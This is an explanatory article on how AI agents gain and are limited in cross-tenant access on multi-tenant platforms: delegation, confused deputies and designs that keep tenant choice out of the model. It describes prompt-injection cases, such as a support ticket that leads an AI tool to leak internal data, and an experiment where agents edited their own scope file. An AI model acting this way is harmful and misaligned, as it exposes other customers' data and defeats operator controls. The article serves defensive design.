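# Cross-tenant access by AI agents: how temporary authority is requested, approved and logged

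## Tenants, agents and the reasons to cross a tenant boundary

Many companies rent their business software from a vendor that runs one platform for all of them. Each customer is a tenant, and the vendor promises that no tenant can see or change what belongs to another. Access that crosses this boundary is called cross-tenant access. It can be a breach, but it can also be ordinary work, such as when a hotel group compares bookings at two of its hotels or a support engineer looks inside the account of a customer whose system has failed. AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by calling tools. Somebody has to decide where the agent's authority in the second tenant comes from, who approves it and what record is kept of its use.

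A tenant is usually a business, but the word stretches. Microsoft's *SaaS and multitenant solution architecture* also counts a family using a consumer product, and a department that shares an internal platform with other departments. (In Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, "tenant" means a single directory, which is a different idea and a regular source of confusion.)

AWS's *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies* calls crossing a tenant boundary a potentially "un-recoverable" event for a software-as-a-service business. Such a crossing can result from a software bug as well as an attack. In June 2025 the work-management company Asana took offline the server that AI tools used to reach its customers' data. According to UpGuard (2025), Asana had found a bug that could have shown one organisation's projects and tasks to users in others. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have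 exposed your data* puts the exposure at about a month.

### Separate databases, shared tables and row-level security

The most thorough way to keep tenants apart is to install a separate copy of the application, with its own database, for each one. Microsoft's *Multitenant SaaS database tenancy patterns* rates the isolation as high and the database cost as the highest of any design, because every database needs enough capacity for its own peak load. A cheaper design runs one application for all tenants but still gives each its own database. Those databases can share a pool of computing power, and the vendor can restore one tenant's data to an earlier point without affecting the others.

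The cheapest option is to put every tenant's rows in the same tables, with a column that identifies the tenant. This scales to millions of small customers but, in Microsoft's words, "necessarily sacrifices tenant isolation", because the boundary is now a condition in a query. For example, a query for hotel A's reservations must include the condition that the tenant column equals hotel A. If a developer forgets the condition, the query still runs without an error and returns every hotel's reservations.

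Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied a commercial hotel-management platform of this kind. They point out that when *n* tools read *m* tables, there are on the order of *n* × *m* places where the filter can be missing. They also found a version of the mistake that is easier to overlook, in which a query filters the reservations table correctly but then joins it to an unfiltered customer table. On their platform, a shared guest registry can link a booking at one hotel to a guest record that another hotel created. In the worst relationship they audited, 15.72% of rows crossed a tenant boundary in this way, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number.

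Row-level security moves the condition out of the application and into the database engine. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes one implementation, in which an administrator attaches a policy containing a true-or-false expression to a table. The engine evaluates the expression for each row before it applies the conditions in the user's own query, and rows that fail don't appear. If row security is on and the table has no policy, the query returns no rows, so forgetting to write a policy hides data rather than leaking it. Superusers bypass the policies. By default, so does the account that owns the table, so an application that logs in as the owner of its own tables gets no protection unless someone switches on a further setting. Checks on references between tables also bypass the policies and can reveal information about rows that the user cannot see.

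AWS's *The isolation mindset* draws two rules from practice that also apply to agents. First, passing a login or an interface's permission check is not the same as isolation, so a valid login alone doesn't isolate an agent from other tenants. Second, the developers of each service shouldn't be responsible for enforcing isolation, because one of them will eventually cross a boundary by accident.

### How a tool call reaches the data

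A language model produces text and cannot open a database connection itself. When an agent needs data, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, then executes or refuses the request. In many deployments, the harness forwards the call to a separate tool server, which reads and writes the data.

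The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this exchange. It originated at Anthropic and, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it accepts. A client application sends the model's calls to that server.

The announcement of the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), prints a sample call to a tool named `search` with one argument, the word "otters". A call for hotel bookings has the same shape, perhaps with a hotel number as the argument. Who wrote that number matters for security. Baig and colleagues stress that argument values are model output. The user didn't type them, and nobody can derive them from the user's identity. They depend on everything the model has read so far, including documents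 and database rows that it fetched.

The credential, which travels separately, is the token or key that proves who is asking and what they may do. It belongs to a principal, the person, service or agent in whose name the request is made. Under the authorisation rules in Model Context Protocol (2025), an authorisation server interacts with the user and issues an access token, the client attaches the token to its requests, and the MCP server accepts or rejects them on that basis. The tool server then typically uses a second credential of its own to access the database. On the hotel platform, the agent holds no database credentials, while the tool server's account can read every row of every table. The database would therefore answer a query about any hotel, and only the tool server's code stops an agent from reaching the wrong hotel's data.

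*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes how this goes wrong on shared agent platforms. Tools often run with the agent's credentials, regardless of what the end user is allowed to see. Search creates a separate problem because it ranks documents by relevance without checking permissions. In the paper's tests, search without an authorisation filter returned other tenants' data in 98 to 100% of probes. The queries did not have to name another tenant, because documents were returned on relevance alone.

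### Who has a proper reason to cross

Microsoft observes that most software-as-a-service applications access one tenant's data at a time. The exceptions involve a working tenant, for which the agent began its current task, and a target tenant, which the agent also needs to access. There are three kinds of exception, which differ in who can approve the access.

**One principal, several tenants.** The manager of a hotel group asks an agent working on hotel A to pull the same figures for hotel B. The manager's entitlement, the full set of tenants and actions the platform permits that person, covers both hotels. The data is hotel B's bookings and revenue, plus its guests' personal details. If the group owns both hotels, it can consent, and did so when an administrator set up the manager's account. If the hotels have different owners and the group only runs them, each owner has to agree, most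 likely in the management contract. In both cases, the entitlement establishes that the manager may see hotel B's data, but not whether the current task requires it.

**Platform staff inside a customer's tenant.** Vendors need access for support, incident response and moving customers between databases. Microsoft notes that a vendor can reach every customer's database even when each customer has a separate installation under its own subscription. All the data belongs to the customer, and the customer's administrator is the natural person to consent, either ticket by ticket or by contract. A vendor that finds a fault across two hundred tenants overnight can't wait for every customer to reply, so it has to rely on permission that customers gave beforehand. In ordinary support work, an agent investigating customer A's complaint may also try to check whether customer B has the same fault, which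 customer A can't authorise.

**One organisation serving another.** A managed service provider is a firm that runs other companies' IT for them. Its technicians, and now its agents, work in the tenants of many clients. Baig and colleagues remark that credentials spanning several tenants are common in such delegated administration. The data belongs to the client, whose administrator normally gives the client's consent by granting the provider a role. But the clients have no relationship with each other, and some may be competitors. A credential that covers two clients is convenient for the provider, but it rests on two separate agreements, neither of which includes terms on carrying data from one client to the other.

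These differences matter once a platform adds a confirmation prompt. The Model Context Protocol's tool documentation recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. That is reasonable for the hotel manager, who has authority over both hotels. But the support agent's user is a vendor employee or someone at customer A, and the person who should be asked works at customer B.

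### Implicit and explicit elevation

Elevation is a grant of authority beyond an agent's normal scope, in this case authority in a target tenant. Suppose an agent is working for hotel A and has a tool `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`. Elevation is implicit if the model can enter hotel B's number and get the bookings back once the server confirms that the manager's entitlement includes hotel B. The agent's reach then moves from one tenant to another because the model filled in a field. Elevation is explicit if the tool works only for hotel A, and reaching hotel B takes a request to a separate system that names the hotel, the action and the reason. That system decides, issues a credential that covers hotel B for half an hour, and records the decision.

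The server in the first design makes the check a competent team would write. When a principal *p* requests tenant *t*, it returns the rows if *t* is in *p*'s entitlement and refuses otherwise. This worked well for decades because the client was fixed code, and code written to request hotel A kept requesting hotel A. When a model chooses *t*, the same check lets the agent read any tenant in the manager's entitlement, so an agent that started on one of a manager's forty hotels can read all forty.

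*IAM Design for Multi-Tenant AI Platforms*, a blog post by the platform engineer woxff, shows how the explicit version can work. Each task starts with a token that contains the tenant, the task number and the smallest workable set of permissions. When the agent needs other permissions, it exchanges that token for a new, equally narrow one instead of adding permissions to the original, and the platform logs the exchange. In the post's example, an agent goes from reading to writing within one tenant, but an exchange for a different tenant could follow the same pattern, provided that a policy outside the model decides whether to allow it. The platform also identifies the tenant from the token it issued and ignores any tenant the agent reports.

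### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Security engineers had a name for the underlying problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could run the compiler and give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in SYSX/STAT, so the operators had given it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing records, SYSX/BILL, were in the same directory. A user entered the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

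The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that is led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds none adequate. Forbidding output to SYSX would block people with legitimate access to it, and checking for the name BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but soon found programs that needed more than two authorities.

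Hardy concluded that the compiler received the name of a file by one route and the right to write to it by another. He proposed using a capability, a single reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its use. A user can hand over a capability only for a file that the user may already write to, so a user without write access to the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it. The `hotel_id` argument has the same defect as the compiler's file name, because it identifies something but its authority comes from elsewhere. So do the identifiers that models carry from one call to the next when using MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns that such a handle "is a name, not a capability", and that servers should check the caller's authorisation against it on every call.

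Tymshare's user had to know the name of the billing file to misdirect the compiler, but a language model can be misdirected with ordinary sentences. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it in order to change what the model does. The Record gives the example of a CV with a hidden line telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview. Willison (2025) summarises a demonstration closer to cross-tenant access, in which an outsider files a support ticket containing instructions and an employee asks an AI tool to deal with it. The tool follows the instructions with the employee's privileges and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that models inherently do not distinguish instructions from data, and suggests treating a model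 as an "inherently confusable deputy". Baig and colleagues use the term stochastic deputy for a model, which may not do the same thing every time as Hardy's compiler did.

### Four views of where the authority should come from

In one approach, an administrator delegates authority over a set of tenants in advance, and the agent keeps that access whether or not its current task needs it. Baig and colleagues instead propose preventing the model from choosing the tenant, by removing the tenant argument from every tool and deriving the permitted tenants from a signed credential. A third approach keeps the agent's normal scope small and has a person approve each temporary elevation. In the fourth, software decides whether to allow each action. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's version, which combines fixed authorisation rules with AI-driven reasoning. In Cloudflare's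 *The Agent Access Model*, the software considers the agent's identity, its task and the sensitive resources the task has already touched, which can only narrow what the task may do next.

A platform can combine these approaches, but their advocates disagree on important points, including whether anything a model writes may trigger an elevation. Those who want a person to approve can accept a request drafted by a model, because the model can't grant it, but this approach depends heavily on reviewers noticing when a request is wrong. Automated approval avoids reviewer fatigue but depends just as heavily on the policy. Every approach also relies on an audit record of who did what, in which tenant and under whose authority, and it is not obvious how much such a record can prove when a manager and the manager's agent use the same credential. Even after a half-hour credential expires, the rows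 that the agent read may still be in its conversation history, in a cache, or in a report it saved in the working tenant.

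## Standing access delegated in advance

Under standing delegation, each customer grants the provider a role when the contract begins, and the provider's agent can use that role whenever work comes up. This helps when the agent finds the same fault in many customers' tenants overnight and the provider can't wait for each of them to reply.

There is a good case for delegating access in advance. The customer's own administrator consents to the role, which can be narrow, and has time to read its terms instead of answering a prompt during an incident. Delegation also improves on earlier practice. *Simplifying Microsoft Resource Management Using Azure Lighthouse*, from Intwo, a firm that sells such services, describes how providers with hundreds of customers had to invite individual accounts into each customer's environment and maintain the permissions by hand. Each additional account increases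 the risk that someone will forget to close one. Administrators have used delegation's consent screens, logs and revocation buttons with human technicians for years, so a provider can add an agent without building a new approval system.

### AWS roles and the external ID

On AWS, the boundary between tenants is the account, and a customer gives an outside firm access by creating a role. AWS explains the procedure with a fictional company, Example Corp, which monitors cloud spending for many customers.

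1. Example Corp gives the customer its AWS account number and an identifier that is unique to that customer, the external ID.
2. The customer creates a role in its own account and attaches two policies. The trust policy lets Example Corp's account use the role on condition that the request includes the right external ID. The permission policy sets out what the role allows, for instance read-only access.
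3. The customer sends Example Corp the role's full name, known as its ARN.
4. When there is work to do, Example Corp calls an operation named `AssumeRole` with the ARN and the external ID. If the request satisfies the trust policy, AWS returns temporary credentials.

The credentials expire, but Example Corp can request new ones at any time until the customer changes or deletes the role. This makes it standing access, even though the customer never shares a long-lived key.

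The external ID guards against a version of Hardy's confused deputy. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a second customer who signs up with Example Corp and enters the first customer's ARN, which isn't a secret, as its own. Without a further check, Example Corp would assume the first customer's role and give the results to the second. If the first customer's external ID is 12345 and the second's is 67890, Example Corp sends 67890 with the second customer's request. AWS refuses the request because the first customer's trust policy requires 12345.

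Anyone with permission to view the role can read the external ID, so it isn't a secret either. It works because Example Corp attaches the ID of whichever customer made the request, and customers can't change it. If customers could choose their own IDs, the second customer could choose 12345.

The security firm Praetorian found that 37% of 90 vendors had not implemented the external ID correctly, according to FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access*. AWS now advises providers to try assuming each new customer's role without the ID, and not to store the role's ARN if the attempt succeeds.

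The external ID stops one customer from misleading Example Corp into using another customer's role, but only if Example Corp reliably tracks which customer each request is for. An agent can make this unreliable. Suppose an agent working for customer A calls a tool with customer B's name, and the tool looks up B's ARN and external ID. AWS grants the request because both values are correct. To prevent this, the harness has to set the customer when the task starts, so that the model can't choose it.

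### Azure Lighthouse and GDAP

Azure Lighthouse is Microsoft's service for managing other organisations' Azure resources. A customer delegates a subscription or a resource group (both containers for Azure resources) to a provider. Microsoft says the provider can then give its own users access within the limits the customer set. Those users never get an account in the customer's directory. According to Microsoft's *Cross-tenant management experiences*, they sign in to the provider's tenant and reach every delegated customer's resources from there, with the role each customer granted.

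Azure Lighthouse gives access only to the management layer, according to Microsoft's comparison of its delegation services. A technician can configure a storage account but can't use the delegation to read the files in it, or to read stored passwords and keys. Lighthouse excludes the Owner role and every role that includes access to data. The customer's activity log records who changed what, and Microsoft notes that the customer can remove the access completely at any time.

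Lighthouse doesn't cover a customer's directory of users and administrators, or Microsoft 365. For those, providers long relied on delegated administrative privileges, or DAP. Microsoft's *Granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) API overview* says DAP let a partner act indefinitely as Global Administrator, the most powerful role in the directory, in a customer's tenant.

Microsoft's *NOBELIUM targeting delegated administrative privileges to facilitate broader attacks* (2021) reported that the state-backed group behind the 2020 SolarWinds compromise had been targeting cloud and managed service providers since May 2021 to reach their customers, a method Microsoft called "compromise-one-to-compromise-many". The group took over providers' accounts through phishing, password guessing and stolen tokens, without needing a flaw in any Microsoft product, and then used the access that customers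 had already granted. In one intrusion it went through four providers to reach its target. Microsoft added that providers and customers often neither audited delegated privileges nor disabled them when the work was over.

Granular delegated admin privileges, or GDAP, replace that arrangement. The provider requests particular roles for a limited period, and the customer must explicitly approve them. Microsoft says an unanswered request lapses after 90 days. The provider can also divide its staff by customer, according to Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)*, so a technician who serves one client need not have access to the others.

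Microsoft has since built another service, Entra Tenant Governance, on the same technology. It also suits a single company with many tenants of its own. Microsoft contrasts it with Lighthouse, which brings customers' resources into the provider's view so that a technician can sign in once for all customers. Tenant Governance instead places a proxy for the provider's staff in each customer's tenant, and the technician signs in to each customer separately. Only the provider's conditional access policies (the rules about the circumstances in which an identity may sign in) apply under Lighthouse, while the customer's apply under Tenant Governance.

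### How the delegation reaches agents

Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft agent that investigates faults in running software, may run in one Entra tenant while the code and logs it needs are in another. Microsoft's *Cross-Tenant Connector Access* recommends connecting the tenants with a managed identity and a federated credential. Azure issues a managed identity to software so that nobody has to handle a password. A federated credential is a rule for accepting one identity's token as proof of another.

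The setup happens once. An administrator in the agent's tenant registers an application that other tenants can use and adds a federated credential that trusts the agent's managed identity. The target tenant then consents to the application, which creates a local identity for it there, called a service principal. The service principal also needs permissions, such as Reader on a code project or Database Viewer on a database in Kusto, Microsoft's store for large volumes of logs.

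No person takes part when the agent requests something from the target tenant. The agent's managed identity obtains a token and presents it to Entra to act as the application. Entra checks the token against the federated credential. The code repository or database then controls access according to the service principal's permissions in the target tenant.

Microsoft recommends the method for production because it is durable, runs unattended and doesn't depend on any one user. It suggests an ordinary user sign-in mainly for testing. With a user sign-in, the agent inherits the user's permissions in the target tenant, and the connection stops working when the sign-in lapses or the user changes jobs. These failures are a nuisance for an operations team, but they also happen to limit how long the agent has access, and the recommended method removes that limit.

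In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) told service providers that Agent 365, its product for managing AI agents, worked within a single tenant. By August, Microsoft (2026) had begun a public preview in which administrators can list agents across connected tenants, install them in some or all of those tenants, and block them. GDAP authorises these actions. AdminDroid, which makes administration software, says that the administrator needs a supported role in each tenant, and that a Global Reader can view agents but can't install or block them.

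In this preview, the administrator crosses the tenant boundary, not the agent. An agent installed in forty tenants has separate permissions in each, and installing it doesn't by itself let the copy in one tenant read another tenant's data. But the preview lets one person with the right roles install the same agent in all forty, so a mistake in choosing the agent or its permissions can affect all of them.

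### How much one manipulation can reach

The main objection to standing access is about its size. Baig and colleagues express it as a formula. Let *p* be a principal, *E*(*p*) the set of tenants in its entitlement, and Rows(*t*) the data of tenant *t*. If an attacker can influence which tenant the model names, the data within reach is

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), taken over every *t* in *E*(*p*).

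The symbol ⋃ means union, so the result is everything that belongs to any tenant on the list, not only what belongs to the working tenant. If a manager's forty hotels each hold 5,000 guest records, one successful prompt injection can expose 200,000 records instead of 5,000.

Most principals on the hotel platform that Baig and colleagues studied have small entitlements, but operators of large portfolios have far larger ones. A service provider is the extreme case because its combined entitlement spans unrelated companies.

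The formula gives the worst case because Baig and colleagues deliberately assume that the attacker controls the model completely. It doesn't estimate how often an injection succeeds. It also treats everything in a tenant as readable, which overstates the damage when roles are narrow. If the role covers only maintenance logs, each Rows(*t*) shrinks to that tenant's maintenance logs. Narrowing the role doesn't reduce the number of tenants, though, and an agent that can read three hundred companies' logs can still mix them up or be tricked into handing them over.

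A provider can reduce the number of tenants an agent can reach without giving up standing delegation. On AWS, each customer's role requires its own `AssumeRole` call, so a provider could start a separate process for each task and let it assume only one customer's role. The customers' existing consent would still apply, and a manipulated agent would reach only one tenant. Baig and colleagues get a similar effect within one platform by removing the tenant argument from the tools. Both designs address the objection by limiting how much of the provider's standing authority the agent can use at once, though the provider may still hold authority over every customer.

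### Stolen tokens and shared blueprints

Standing access can also fail without anyone manipulating a model. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, owned by the software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where companies keep client and sales records. For these connections, Drift held OAuth tokens, which let one application use another without the user's password.

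The Record reports that an attacker had access to a Salesloft account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025, got into Drift's AWS environment, and stole the tokens for customers' integrations. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker then exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 August and at least 18 August, and searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token.

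Google's threat analysts told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. They said a single token stolen from Salesloft had given access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Salesforce described the number of affected customers as "small".

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone tricked the chatbot. The thief took over Drift's entitlement, and the formula applied without any prompt injection. A calendar application with the same tokens would have exposed its customers in the same way. The case is therefore good evidence of what happens when one supplier holds live access to hundreds of tenants, but it reveals little about how language models behave.

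Microsoft's identity system for agents, Entra Agent ID, concentrates authority in a comparable way. Organisations create agent identities from a template called a blueprint. A software company can publish one blueprint, and customers can create agents from it in their own tenants, up to 250 per tenant. The blueprint holds the credentials for all of them. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) found that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can therefore gain access to every agent made from it, in any tenant. Ordinary multi-tenant applications carry the same kind of risk, but each has only one identity per tenant.

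The customer's safety therefore depends on how well the publisher guards the blueprint. Datadog Security Labs points out that a customer can't see or manage the credentials of a blueprint from another tenant, and compares granting permissions to such an agent with granting them to the outside company itself. It suggests creating a local copy of the blueprint where the developer allows it, so that the customer controls the credentials.

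Compass Security, another security firm, independently confirmed that the holder of a blueprint's credential can authenticate in customers' tenants. Microsoft blocks agents from receiving some dangerous permissions, but not all. When Compass tried to assign 1,041 different permissions to agent identities, Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that Compass classes as dangerous to a whole tenant.

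### Narrow roles, expiry, conditional access and monitoring

Defenders of standing delegation can answer that these failures come from poor administration. They can say that nobody should have had indefinite Global Administrator rights, and that a well-run provider today would give its agent a narrow role with an end date, restrict where it can sign in and monitor what it does.

Narrow roles are the best part of this approach. An agent whose only access is a Lighthouse role can't use that role to read the contents of a customer's storage, whatever text it is given. But many agents are useful because they read data. Azure SRE Agent, for example, needs to query logs to investigate a fault, and logs can contain customer details or passwords that a developer recorded by mistake.

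Expiry deals with the forgotten grants that Microsoft complained about in 2021, but it does less against a quick attacker. The known thefts through Drift took about ten days, so a grant lasting several months would probably have been live throughout. Limiting a role to the hours when someone needs it would help more, but someone would then have to activate it each time, which is already a move towards temporary elevation.

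Microsoft says that software identities can't perform multifactor authentication, and that its conditional access policies for them cover only single-tenant service principals registered in the organisation's own tenant. The policies exclude multitenant applications and managed identities. The recommended setup for Azure SRE Agent combines a managed identity with a multitenant application, so the policies cover neither.

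Agents with their own Entra identities are easier to control, because Microsoft lets an administrator apply one policy to a blueprint and cover every current and future agent made from it. But the policy governs whether an agent may obtain a token, and an agent that has just read a malicious support ticket still has the same identity and a genuine credential.

How well a customer can monitor delegated administrators depends on what its logs record. In March 2026 documentation preserved in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), Microsoft promised that the customer's sign-in and audit logs would capture everything these administrators do. Microsoft's comparison of Lighthouse and Tenant Governance is more qualified. It says that a technician's actions appear in the customer's audit log, but that the sign-in appears only if one of the customer's own conditional access policies evaluates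 it. Logs are worth having, though in the Drift attack they helped only after the data was gone. The attacker deleted the jobs that had run the queries, but Larsen and colleagues report that the logs survived, so companies could still look for signs of what they had lost.

All four measures can work as intended and still miss the most important case here, in which an agent uses its access to one customer's data for another customer's task. Suppose the provider's agent is investigating an outage at customer A and opens customer B's logs to see whether B has the same fault. Its role at B is read-only and hasn't expired, it connects from the usual machine, and B's log records the query accurately. The agent then pastes an extract from B's logs into A's ticket. B agreed to let the provider read its logs, but nobody decided whether a task for A was a good enough reason to read them.

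## Taking the choice of tenant away from the model

A provider's agent with delegated access needs only a request from its model to open customer B's logs during a task for customer A. Baig and colleagues want to remove the model's ability to make that request, so that no text it writes can select a tenant.

If the tools have no field for a tenant, even an attacker who controls the model completely can't make it name hotel B in a valid call. The alternatives depend on how the model behaves. A developer can instruct it to request only hotel A's data, but that instruction sits in the same context as an attacker's text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow the right one. A developer can also add a filter that detects prompt injection. Baig and colleagues think such filters are worth having, but every filter misses some attacks. One that misses 1% would let through about 50 of 5,000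 attempts.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives similar advice. It recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that limits what the system can do, rather than relying only on keeping malicious text away from the model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

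### The five invariants

Baig and colleagues turn the idea into five invariants, which are properties that the tool server must always have. The first is that no tool accepts an argument that selects a tenant. On a hotel platform, the change looks like this:

```
Before:  get_reservations(hotel_id, status, date_from, limit)
After:   get_reservations(status, date_from, limit)
```

The model can still specify a booking status, a starting date and a number of rows, but the server determines which hotels the answer may cover.

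Supabase, which hosts databases, has an MCP server that can either let the model choose a project or restrict it to one. By default, the server can reach every project in the user's organisation, and a tool such as `get_project_url` takes a `project_id`. If the user adds one project's identifier to the server's address, the server removes that field from its tools, and also removes the tools that list projects and organisations. Supabase recommends this setting. A project can be a tenant, as it would be for a web agency that keeps each client's database in its own project.

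With the tenant argument gone, the second invariant requires the server to take the scope only from a token whose signature it has checked against the identity provider's public keys. On the hotel platform, the token lists the user's hotels as group names, each containing a hotel number and a role. A gateway deletes any header in which the client states its own identity. The signature matters because an agent may be able to change its scope without the argument. In an experiment by Baig and colleagues, some agents that couldn't name another hotel instead edited the file that held their scope.

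Supabase's setting meets the first invariant but apparently not the second. The user logs in to an organisation, but the project comes from the server address in the client's configuration, so a coding agent that can edit that configuration could point the connection at another project. Google's toolbox for connecting agents to databases is a closer match. According to *AuthServices*, a developer can mark a tool's parameter as authenticated, and the toolbox then replaces its value with a field from the user's identity token.

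Software must still parse a signed token carefully. During development, Baig and colleagues found that the pattern they used to recognise hotel numbers also accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic and Devanagari. Python converts these to the same integers as the digits 0 to 9, so group names that looked different to an administrator gave access to the same hotel. Their system now accepts only the digits 0 to 9, with no leading zeros.

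The third invariant is that software below the individual tool applies the tenant filter, so the developer of a new tool can't leave it out. The filter can be in the database engine or in a single application module.

The fourth extends the filter to every joined table. Developers can't easily guess which joins are dangerous. About two fifths of the relationships between tables that Baig and colleagues audited crossed a tenant boundary at least once. The link to the shared guest registry was the worst, but a different relationship from the same table crossed a boundary in only 0.0014% of rows. In their design, a developer declares a join instead of writing it in SQL. The query builder then adds the tenant condition to the joined table and rejects any table that isn't on an approved list.

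The fifth invariant is that the server minimises personal data in everything it returns. One function masks telephone numbers and email addresses in every tool's output and reduces dates of birth to a year. It leaves guests' names alone because a front-desk manager needs to know who is arriving. There is no switch to turn the masking off. The function recognises personal data by column name, so it masks a hotel's switchboard number if the column is called `phone`, and it misses a guest's number if the column name doesn't indicate personal data. Masking doesn't prevent a cross-tenant read, but it reduces the personal data one can expose.

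These invariants mostly concern database queries, but agents also search documents, and Arceo and Narsing apply the same approach to those searches. Their system labels each document with its tenant when it enters the collection, takes the user's attributes from a verified token, and filters the search on the server. The filter should run during the search where possible. If it runs afterwards, other tenants' documents can fill most of the top results, and removing them leaves the user with few or no results, even though nothing leaks.

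### Enforcement in the database or in one module

For the third invariant, Baig and colleagues describe two places to put the filter. The difference matters most when some code goes around it.

In the stronger design, the database engine enforces the boundary. The application's account can read views, which are stored queries that contain the tenant filter, but it has no permission to read the underlying tables. If a developer writes code that queries the reservations table directly, the database returns an error. Databases with row-level security can enforce the same boundary with a policy on the table.

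The weaker design leaves the database unchanged and sends all queries through one application module. The module accepts only query objects from its own builder, which adds the tenant filter every time and won't work without an entitlement. If a developer passes it ordinary SQL, the program stops with a type error, so a forgotten filter causes a crash instead of a silent leak. But the account behind the module can still read every row in the database, so code that opens its own database connection can get every tenant's data.

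Baig and colleagues run the weaker design in production because changing the production database needs formal approval. They have tried the views only on a local copy. Their software does not start until an operator chooses one of the two designs, so that nobody gets the weaker one by default.

The database product also limits how strong the boundary can be. SQL Server can lock the scope for as long as a connection lasts. MySQL keeps the scope in a variable that the application's account can change at any time, so the views enforce the boundary only if nobody runs a statement that changes the variable.

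Reusing database connections creates another risk. Applications usually keep a pool of open connections because opening one takes time. If a connection still carries the last user's scope when the next user gets it, the next user sees the last user's tenants, even if every query is correct. Baig and colleagues avoid this by opening a new connection for each request. This takes 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical 30-millisecond query, although their figure includes the delay from a VPN and would be lower if the two machines were close together. They had called the delay negligible before measuring it, and now think that pooling connections and resetting the scope each time is worth reconsidering.

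Query time depends on how many hotels are in scope. With ten hotels, the module's query took a median of 1.1 seconds, and the query form used by the views took 0.9. With twenty, the medians were 10.1 and 1.5 seconds. Somewhere between ten and fifteen hotels, the database switches the module's query from the index on the tenant column to a much slower one. Baig and colleagues attribute most of the delay to a missing index rather than to isolation itself, but they couldn't add the index to the copy they were testing. On their platform, the views are both safer and faster than the module, whose slow queries affect managers with many hotels.

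### Principals who can reach several tenants

Those managers are also where the security argument is weakest. Let *σ* be any sequence of tool calls in a session belonging to principal *p*, including calls that an attacker chose. With *E*(*p*) again standing for the tenants in the entitlement, the goal that Baig and colleagues set is

Rows(*σ*) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(*t*), taken over every *t* in *E*(*p*).

The goal requires every row the agent receives to belong to a tenant that the principal may see. The formula in the previous section gave this same set of tenants as the damage from one successful injection. For a receptionist at hotel A, the set contains only hotel A, so meeting the goal keeps the agent out of every other hotel's data. But if the principal manages forty hotels, an agent working on hotel A can read data from the other thirty-nine and still meet the goal.

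Removing the tenant argument can make the agent read data from more tenants. In the paper's security argument, each query is restricted to tenants in *E*(*p*). If the server applies only that restriction, a call to `get_reservations` for hotel A's task can return bookings from all forty hotels. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their goal confines an agent to the tenants its credential covers, not necessarily to the one intended for the session. Their experiment was narrower, because the session supplied a single hotel to the tool that had no tenant argument.

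The design also covers tools that must work on one tenant at a time. An earlier tool returns the tenants in the principal's entitlement, the caller selects one, and the server checks that the selection is on the list. The selection can't extend the entitlement, but the design doesn't require a person to make it. If the model makes it, the server again returns hotel B's data whenever *t* is in *E*(*p*), which is the check that removing the argument was supposed to replace. An instruction in a guest's note to switch to hotel B could influence the selection just as it could have influenced the old `hotel_id` field.

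Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, uses this two-step pattern in a live product. According to Atlassian's *Supported tools*, an agent must first call a tool that lists every site the user can reach, with an identifier called a `cloudId` for each. Every later call needs a `cloudId`. A consultant who works in several clients' sites therefore needs only one connection, but the agent has all the identifiers in its context from the start, and the model chooses which one to use.

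Choosing the tenant before the model runs keeps that choice away from the model. The manager can pick hotel A from a menu, or a dispatcher (the ordinary software that starts tasks) can read it from the work order. The identity provider then issues the agent a token for hotel A alone, while the manager keeps their full entitlement. Within that session *E*(*p*) has one member, so the agent can read only hotel A's rows and the model has no tenant to choose.

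A lot of cross-tenant work fits this arrangement. To compare two hotels, the dispatcher can start one task for each and have fixed code compare the figures. A vendor that needs to check two hundred tenants for a fault can run a script that starts two hundred tasks, each with its own credential. In both cases, no agent has access to more than one tenant. But somebody has to know which tenants are involved at the start. If an agent finds halfway through an investigation that hotel A's missing booking probably went to hotel B, neither the menu nor the work order will include B.

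### A ceiling fixed when the task starts

Cloudflare's rule for that situation is that a running task never gains authority. Its Agent Access Model starts with a task template, which describes what one kind of task may do. A person, or a system acting on a person's standing authority, defines the template once, and each new task uses it. A company therefore needs a policy for each kind of task rather than for each run, of which there may be thousands.

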